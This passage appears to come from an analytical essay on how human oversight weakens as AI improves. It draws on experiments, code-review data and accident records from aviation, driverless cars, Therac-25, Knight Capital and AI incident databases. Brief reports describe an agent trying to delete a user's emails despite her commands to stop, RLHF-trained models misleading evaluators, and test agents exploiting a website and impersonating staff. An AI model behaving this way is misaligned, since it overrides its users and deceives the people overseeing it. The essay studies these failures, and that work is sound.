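Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran an experiment, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, on whether better AI makes its users less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from their test scores. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and more accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

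The main analysis covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check and the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect. The score from 1 to 10 also reflects recruiters' confidence in each decision.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed its advice | Correct decisions | Score (1–10) | Seconds per application |
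|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly spent more time on each application, about 50% more than the others. The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the weaker AI made one percentage point more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. Their lead on the ten-point score is at the edge of statistical significance.

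Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the instructions also described the two systems differently, for example as performing "well" or "very well", so the accuracy figures may not have caused the effect. He adds that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, while the recruiters using it were right 74% of the time, so he would remove the recruiters from this task.

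The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of m. A recruiter is correct after following good advice or rejecting bad advice, so the gap between the share of correct decisions and the share of advice followed indicates how much bad advice recruiters accepted. Those with the 85% AI apparently accepted about half of its wrong recommendations, and those with the 75% AI only about one in twenty. It is hard to believe that people who were right 72% of the time unaided caught so many errors, so the size of the difference is doubtful. The same calculation suggests that the two groups had similar overall accuracy because recruiters with the 75% AI also rejected more of its good advice, about 31% compared with 22%.

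Dell'Acqua had predicted the result with a model in which people check only when checking is worth the effort. Suppose a recruiter checks whenever the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and that checking always reveals the right answer. If the chance of error is 20% in every case, the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. If it is 5%, the recruiter checks nothing and gets 5% of cases wrong. If it is 0.1%, the recruiter still checks nothing but gets only 0.1% wrong. Errors therefore rise and then fall as the AI improves.

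Assuming that checking always works exaggerates the rise, since real recruiters working alone made many mistakes. Dell'Acqua notes that with imperfect checking, a very weak AI would no longer give perfect results, though the dip in the middle would remain. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people's effort depends on how good they believe the AI is, and that belief may be wrong.

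### Nurses and misleading predictions

People can also miss an AI's errors while paying full attention. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a controlled experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

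The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), their own account of the study, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means that the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger fall means that participants worried more about the patients who were not in danger.

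Participants made these mistakes on cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Notes pointing to the relevant data could have exposed a bad prediction, but they made no significant difference. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. If they are right, telling reviewers to concentrate will not help much.

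Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy was about 82% when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

Neither study varied how often the AI was wrong, so they show that m can be high, but not that it rises as errors become rarer. The nursing results also illustrate why a better AI may still be safer overall. If every case were as extreme as the best and worst in the study, AI would improve the average rating as long as it was right in more than about 64% of cases. Greater accuracy would raise the average further, although each remaining error would do as much damage as before.

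### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes medical skill comes from a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They measured how often doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen had become routine there, but doctors still did some procedures without it.

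*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the figures for these unassisted procedures. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that higher detection rates reduce later cancers and deaths.

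All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected so large a drop. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients or a change of season. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to the AI's prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill, and trainees may respond differently from experts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards, though the study followed only six doctors.

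A simple model in *The Institutional Window* connects lost skill with rare errors. It assumes that people learn when they deal with the AI's failures and forget when they leave the work to it. To keep their skill from declining, they must stay engaged in at least this share of the work:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Suppose people learn from failures ten times as fast as they forget. They then need to stay engaged in 33% of the work when the AI fails in 20% of cases, 83% when it fails in 2%, and 98% when it fails in 0.2%. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the AI would save them almost no work.

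The result depends on how much people learn from checking *correct* work. If they learn nothing from it, the figures above apply. If they learn half as much as they do from dealing with a failure, the required share rises only from 14% to 17% as the AI's failure rate falls from 20% to 0.2%. *The Institutional Window* is right that the effect disappears completely only when people learn as much from correct work as from failures, but the effect can become too small to matter well before that. Organisations can also give people practice deliberately. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular work without AI, modelled on the requirement that pilots sometimes fly without the autopilot.

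### More output than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to a codebase that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

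The company reached its target in the tenth month, and review changed a great deal along the way:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. Together, the figures imply that the number of changes no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

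The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, so reviewers do not seem to have let through a larger proportion of bad changes. The number of these reversals still rose by about 40%, but each developer's output grew faster. This is a small example of how the total number of errors can rise while the error rate falls. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects, including ones nobody has noticed yet.

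This study is observational. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the company changed in other ways over the same months. The researchers estimated AI's effect on productivity by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, but their figures on review are only trends at one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

Open-source projects show a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect a few very active people. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50%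 in early 2024 to below 30%.

### Methods that are hard to follow

When reviewers can't follow an AI's methods, as Anthropic warned could happen with Mythos Preview, they have to judge the result by how convincing it looks.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

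Supervision is harder still when the AI knows more than its supervisor. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, the World Economic Forum gives scores of roughly 65% for human experts and 94% for the leading model in 2026. If their errors were unrelated, then on questions that only one of them got right, it would be the model about 89% of the time. An expert who learned this would reasonably defer to the model in most disagreements, including those where the expert had found a real error.

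### The cost of paying for vigilance

Employers could try to keep m low by paying people to stay alert. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models this problem formally. A reviewer chooses how much effort to put into checking an AI's work. More effort catches more errors, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The employer can't see the effort and bases pay only on whether the final result is accurate. Under these assumptions, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

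As a simplified example, suppose checking a result takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and catches 80% of errors, while a reviewer who doesn't check catches none. Each uncaught error costs the firm $5,000. The firm pays a bonus for every correct result and can't recover the money by cutting basic pay. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. The table shows what happens as errors become rarer.

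| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per result | Loss that checking prevents per result | Does the firm pay for checking? | Remaining expected loss per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $400 | Yes | $100 |
| 2% | $62.50 | $80 | Yes | $20 |
| 1% | $125 | $40 | No | $50 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $4 | No | $5 |

When the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the firm stops checking and its expected loss rises from $20 to $50. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a dollar's worth of effort would prevent $4 of losses, but the firm can't get that effort for a dollar under this bonus scheme.

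A different payment scheme can keep reviewers checking when errors are rare. Suppose the firm pays nothing for correct results and $125 for each real error the reviewer finds. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer has the same incentive to check, but the firm pays in only 0.8% of cases, an average of $1 per result. Someone has to confirm that the reported errors are real, and reviewers may dislike long periods of careful work without reward. The paradox therefore comes from paying for accurate results, and employers who can reward the checking itself may avoid it.

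According to Knowledge at Wharton, firms that can't may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Of these, only relying on the AI alone raises m, and it may still be the cheapest choice.

### Ways to keep supervision working

Employers can make errors more common by planting some. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans, so that screeners see threats far more often than passengers carry them. Planted errors also solve the payment problem. If a firm plants errors in 5% of results and pays $25 for each one caught, a reviewer who catches 80% earns an average of $1 per result, however good the AI becomes.

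Planted errors also make m measurable. At stage D of the insurance example, the AI makes only about five harmful errors in 10,000 claims, too few to estimate how often the staff miss them. Five hundred planted errors would give a good estimate if they resembled the real ones. That is hard to ensure, because a firm can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. The firm must also remove every planted error that a reviewer misses.

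Boredom doesn't affect automatic checks, and they can keep up with any volume of work. Their value depends on whether they miss the same errors as people do. If software misses 20% of errors and a reviewer misses 40%, together they miss 8% when their failures are independent. If the reviewer misses every error that the software misses, together they miss 20% and the reviewer adds nothing. Software built on the same model as the agent it checks is especially likely to share the agent's mistakes.

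Many programmers already combine their own code review with AI's. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on changes they were reviewing were valid. A quarter used AI to decide which changes within a pull request to focus on.

Directing attention in this way works best when the AI's weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of tasks. If the errors are spread evenly, reviewers have to check every task to find them all. If the errors all occur in one recognisable tenth of the tasks, reviewers can ignore the rest and will find an error in about one in ten of the tasks they check. Knowledge at Wharton therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable.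 Current agents can't be trusted to point out their own weak spots, since the most accurate agent in Princeton's tests was barely better than chance at telling its failures from its successes. Firms would have to learn from experience which kinds of task go wrong.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. Human review may therefore add less as AI improves, even if reviewers stay alert.

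Hospital results can look more favourable because they compare AI-assisted care with usual care. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, describes one such comparison, in which an AI warning system that draws on nurses' expertise shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. This is good evidence that AI can help nurses, but it doesn't show how much nurses contribute to catching the AI's errors.

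### When missed errors outweigh fewer errors

When the chance of a harmful error, p, falls, accident risk on a fixed set of tasks rises only if m grows by a larger factor.

Gradual inattention probably offsets only part of the benefit of rarer errors. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, targets became fifty times rarer, while m, the share missed, grew only about fourfold. A sudden cut in supervision is more dangerous, such as when a firm stops paying for checks after the AI improves modestly. If checking had caught 80% of errors, stopping it multiplies m by five, and the AI would need to make less than a fifth as many errors for fewer to go uncaught than before.

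The growth of m is also limited, because supervision can't miss more than all of the errors. If it misses 40% at first, m can grow by a factor of at most 2.5. If it misses 5%, m can grow twentyfold, so careful supervision can weaken the most. But if the error rate halves every year, the decline offsets even a complete collapse of such supervision within five years. Weaker supervision can therefore cause a temporary rise in accidents, but a lasting rise would require people to keep giving AI more tasks or tasks with higher stakes.

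## What the accident records of planes, cars, software and AI agents show

If accident risk tends to fall and later return as machines improve, the record of some older technology may already show total harm falling as the machines got better, then rising again as people used them more or gave them riskier work. None of the long-run records below clearly shows this pattern. Commercial aviation, which has the best data, is the strongest counterexample.

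### Commercial aviation

In 1959, at the start of the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to Boeing data quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Ten years later the rate was below five, and it kept falling as traffic grew. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Airbus, 2026) lists 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025. The airline trade association IATA (2026), which also counts propeller aircraft, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025.

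Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last ten years with the ten before. Departures rose by 22%, but the fatal accident rate fell by 60%, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved (1.22 × 0.40 ≈ 0.49).

Pilots handed more of the flying to computers over the same decades. Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology:

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten-year average up to |
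|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttle | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

The comparison between the third and fourth generations is the most informative, because both rates cover the same ten years. The older generations flew with older airports, air traffic control and training, so their higher rates are only partly due to the aircraft. Airbus also has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. But the accidents that declined most were the kinds the new technology was meant to prevent. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer in the third generation,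 which added terrain warnings, than in the second. Accidents from loss of control were 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third.

Aviation had the early rise in harm that comes with first adoption, but no second rise later. Few jets flew in 1959, so even a very high accident rate meant only a few crashes. As flying became safe enough to be popular, the number of crashes grew. Deaths in airliner accidents of all kinds peaked in 1972 at more than 2,000, and the long-run trend has been downward since.

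Risk did not return partly because aviation changes slowly. Fourth-generation jets entered service in 1988, and 37 years later they accounted for only 59% of flights. Regulators certify each new type before it carries passengers, and pilots train on it before they fly it. An AI developer may replace its leading model within months, and its customers may switch to the new model the day it is released.

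Airlines also learn from each other's mistakes. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which reveals dangerous errors before they cause deaths. In the 1980s airlines began to train crews to share work and challenge a captain's mistakes. Airbus credits much of the improvement in safety to regulation, training and safety culture, as well as technology.

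As airliners became safer, they still carried a few hundred people from one airport to another, so the loss in a single crash (s) stayed limited even though the number of flights (N) could grow a great deal. The stakes of an AI agent's work have no such limit.

Aviation's protections can also weaken. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to one faulty sensor. Risk rose on this model because Boeing gave the software more control over the tail during development and the American regulator never fully reassessed it. Regulators around the world then grounded every aircraft of the type, most of them for well over a year.

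Annual figures can also obscure the effect of a few disasters. Airlines' overall accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, but deaths rose to 394, mostly because of two crashes, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Boeing's and Airbus' accident statistics for 2025 both exclude the Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Counting it would raise Boeing's total for the decade from 31 fatal accidents to 32, which hardly changes the trend.

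### Cars that need a watching driver

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over, but people are bad at sustaining that kind of attention.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), which American car insurers fund, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction. The results for BMWs were similar.

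Claims data include many minor collisions on slow roads, where drivers seldom use partial automation, so they might have hidden a real benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for one in police records from 17 states, counting only the types of crash that partial automation could prevent. Her first results seemed to show a benefit. Rogues with emergency braking and collision warnings had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without either, and those that also had partial automation had 62% fewer.

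But the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where the system does little, and largest in the dark. Cicchino found that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, which could explain much of the advantage.

These studies don't show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous either. Neither data set records whether the system was on when a crash happened, and newer systems may work better. The results could mean that the technology prevents some errors and causes about as many through inattention, or that it has very little effect. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* warns that partial automation can add new risks when a car doesn't make sure that its driver is paying attention.

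In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and the employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to supervise it, was looking at her phone. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking to stop it from interfering with Uber's own system, so the employee was the last safeguard.

### Driverless cars

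Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has removed the driver completely, and its record is much better. The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million driverless miles and was written by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, 2025). According to Human Progress, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with a reported injury than human drivers over the same distance, and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with a reported injury.

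The best independent check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same cities and years, excluding motorways. Until federal rules changed in June 2025, Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to the government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read every Waymo crash report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

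| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes, so it is weak evidence. Across all four cities, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The injury ratio is lower partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

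Waymo's cars also have fewer insurance claims than human drivers, a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

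There is much less evidence about deaths. No Waymo car in the IIHS study was in a fatal crash, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same 50 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, and each major software change makes the miles driven before it less relevant.

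The evidence also comes from one company, Waymo, which publishes its mileage. The United States does not require companies to do this, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for most of Waymo's competitors. One of them, Cruise, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage data.

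Waymo's growth illustrates the difference between gross and net risk. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human benchmark over its first 7.1 million driverless miles. By March 2026 Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles, and its own figures, relayed by the trade site EVwire, still showed 82% fewer injury crashes, or 707 fewer, which implies that its cars had about 155. The number of crashes has therefore grown roughly in proportion to mileage, while the crash rate relative to human drivers has stayed about the same.

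So gross risk has risen, but net risk has probably fallen. The fall in net risk depends on robotaxis replacing human driving, but they also drive empty between passengers, and cheap rides may lead people to travel more. At 0.32 times the human crash rate, robotaxis would increase total crashes only if they drove more than about three miles for every human mile they replaced.

### When a whole fleet stops

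On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions around the city and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sent requests for confirmation to remote employees when uncertain how to proceed. When hundreds of cars reached dark lights at once, staff couldn't answer all the requests quickly, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

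Crash rates per mile miss this kind of failure because a stationary car drives no miles and usually hits nothing. They also don't show when failures happen. If 1,000 cars each stall for an hour on a random day of the year, a city has about three stalled cars a day, which cause little disruption. The annual statistics would be the same if all 1,000 stalled in the same hour, but fire engines might not get through.

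Crash figures also omit smaller events of this sort. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly summary from the AI Incident Database, lists reports of a Waymo car obstructing an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and of other Waymo cars entering closed construction zones on motorways. To learn how driverless fleets affect a city, regulators would need to record blocked roads and delayed emergency vehicles as well as collisions.

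### Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, at least three of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. The machine treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. Using the strong beam without the target in place could kill the patient.

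Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had built two earlier models in which hardware locks prevented this combination. For the Therac-25, the company reused software from those models and relied on that software in place of many of the locks. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors.

In the accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen then showed the right treatment while the machine prepared the wrong one. The machine gave the patient an overdose and stopped with the unexplained message "Malfunction 54". Because such faults were frequent and usually harmless, the operator pressed a key to continue, and it gave the patient a second overdose.

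The flaw appeared only when someone typed fast, so practice made operators more likely to trigger it. The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same flaw. At the University of Chicago it had been blowing the machine's fuses, but hardware locks protected the patients. The software's good record had depended partly on safeguards that the company later removed.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to a program called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

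Knight's Power Peg program broke a customer's order into many small ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new trading software that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new software on seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

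When the market opened, the signal started the new program on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer stopped when it should have, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

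The program was simple and had worked for years, but it could commit the firm's money thousands of times a minute without anyone's approval. In both this case and the Therac-25 case, the stakes were high because of what people had connected the code to, not because the code had become more capable.

The Therac-25 comes closest to the pattern of risk that falls and then returns, because a period of apparent safety led to weaker protection and then to deaths. But both cases are famous because they ended badly. Many firms have replaced hardware locks with software or left old code in place without a disaster, and nobody has counted them. The two cases therefore show how past success can lead to an accident, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

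### Counts of AI incidents

For AI agents there is no equivalent of accidents per million flights. The most widely used record is the AI Incident Database, which numbers each incident it adds. Its growth over the past year is easy to calculate from Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the roundup of February 2026, together with the later numbers:

| Period in which the database added them | Incident numbers | Total |
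|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

Most of these incidents are not accidents. Of the 148 from May to July, 76 are in groups made up largely of fraud, political manipulation, fake sexual images and other deceptive media, where someone usually meant to harm or deceive. Another 37 involve physical machines such as robotaxis, or errors in court filings and other formal documents, and these are mostly accidents. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those are attacks. In one apparent accident among these 11, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop.

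The dates in the table show when the database added an incident, which can be years after it happened. Atherton warns that clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, the batch from May to July contains many incidents from Kosovo because he searched for earlier cases there.

The newest entries are just as varied. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a trial in Toyooka, Japan, an autonomous bus swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the service. In late October, during safety testing by the company Trajectory Labs, AI agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. The attempted exploit is an intent-based danger, but any mistake that let the test reach an outside organisation would be an accident, so one entry can contain both.

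The OECD (2025) runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news reports. By September 2026 it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. One entry was a study of how agents communicated in a simulation, and it involved no harm. The OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share also falls when journalists write more about AI's finances or politics, so the decline doesn't show that AI has become safer.

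A rise in reported incidents doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous per task unless we also know how many tasks people gave it. The AI Incident Database, which doesn't measure use, added 47% more incidents from May to July 2026 than from August to October 2025. Assuming people reported the same share of incidents in both periods, the rate per task fell by about 27% if use doubled, or rose by about 22% if use grew by only 20%.

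The share of incidents that people report can change too. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much this matters for self-driving cars, the one area with good records. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision and their annual mileage. The researchers compared the official monthly collision counts with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects them mainly from media reports. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for late reporting raised it to at most 0.20.

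They also divided the database's incidents by the miles driven. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile seemed to fall, although the decline was too uncertain to rule out chance. The incident count alone would have shown no improvement. AI agents could likewise be getting safer without a drop in the number of incidents, or their record could be getting worse in ways that never reach the news. A firm that loses a database has good reasons to keep quiet, and many errors cause harm that nobody notices.

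To measure total harm, researchers would also need reports that cover most of the serious accidents and state the losses. Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's monitor provides that for agents.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether good organisation can keep dangerous technology safe. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

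A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to prove otherwise, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land a minute or so apart with few serious accidents. The crews train constantly, check one another's work, and let even junior sailors halt a landing if they see a danger. The group called these high-reliability organisations.

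In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the high-reliability view to do better, but he found so many near-disasters that he came to favour Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard in Duluth shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear. The sabotage alarm, itself a safety device, set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to nuclear-armed aircraft, believing war had begun.

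The theories are hard to test against each other because Perrow predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. Still, aviation's accident rate has stayed low for decades, which counts in favour of the high-reliability view. Perrow classed aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, yet fatal accidents became far rarer as cockpits became more automated.

Waymo's record partly supports both sides. Its crash rate suggests that a careful company can run a complex machine safely in everyday traffic. But what happened during the power cut looks more like a normal accident, because a precaution that worked well for single cars helped to block the streets when every car used it at once.

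The Knight Capital accident closely fits Perrow's description. An old program, a reused signal and a missed server were harmless separately, and the engineers' attempted repair increased the losses. But Knight also lacked basic checks that any high-reliability organisation would have had, such as having a second person confirm the installation. The Therac-25 accidents were mainly a failure of organisation. The manufacturer told hospitals that overdoses were impossible and didn't tell them about earlier accidents elsewhere, so each hospital had to discover the danger for itself.

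AI agents have the two properties that worried Perrow. They can combine tools in ways their owners didn't foresee, and they can act faster than a person can object. They also lack much of what the Berkeley group considered necessary, such as long experience with a stable technology. Leveson and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights in bad conditions, so safety and output seldom conflict. Most companies that use agents are under more pressure to keep working.

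But firms can loosen the coupling of an agent more easily than that of an airliner, which can't pause in mid-air. Railway did this after the PocketOS accident by delaying deletions. An agent may make the same mistake again, but its owner will have time to undo it.

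## Whether mistakes can be catastrophic and whether they correct themselves

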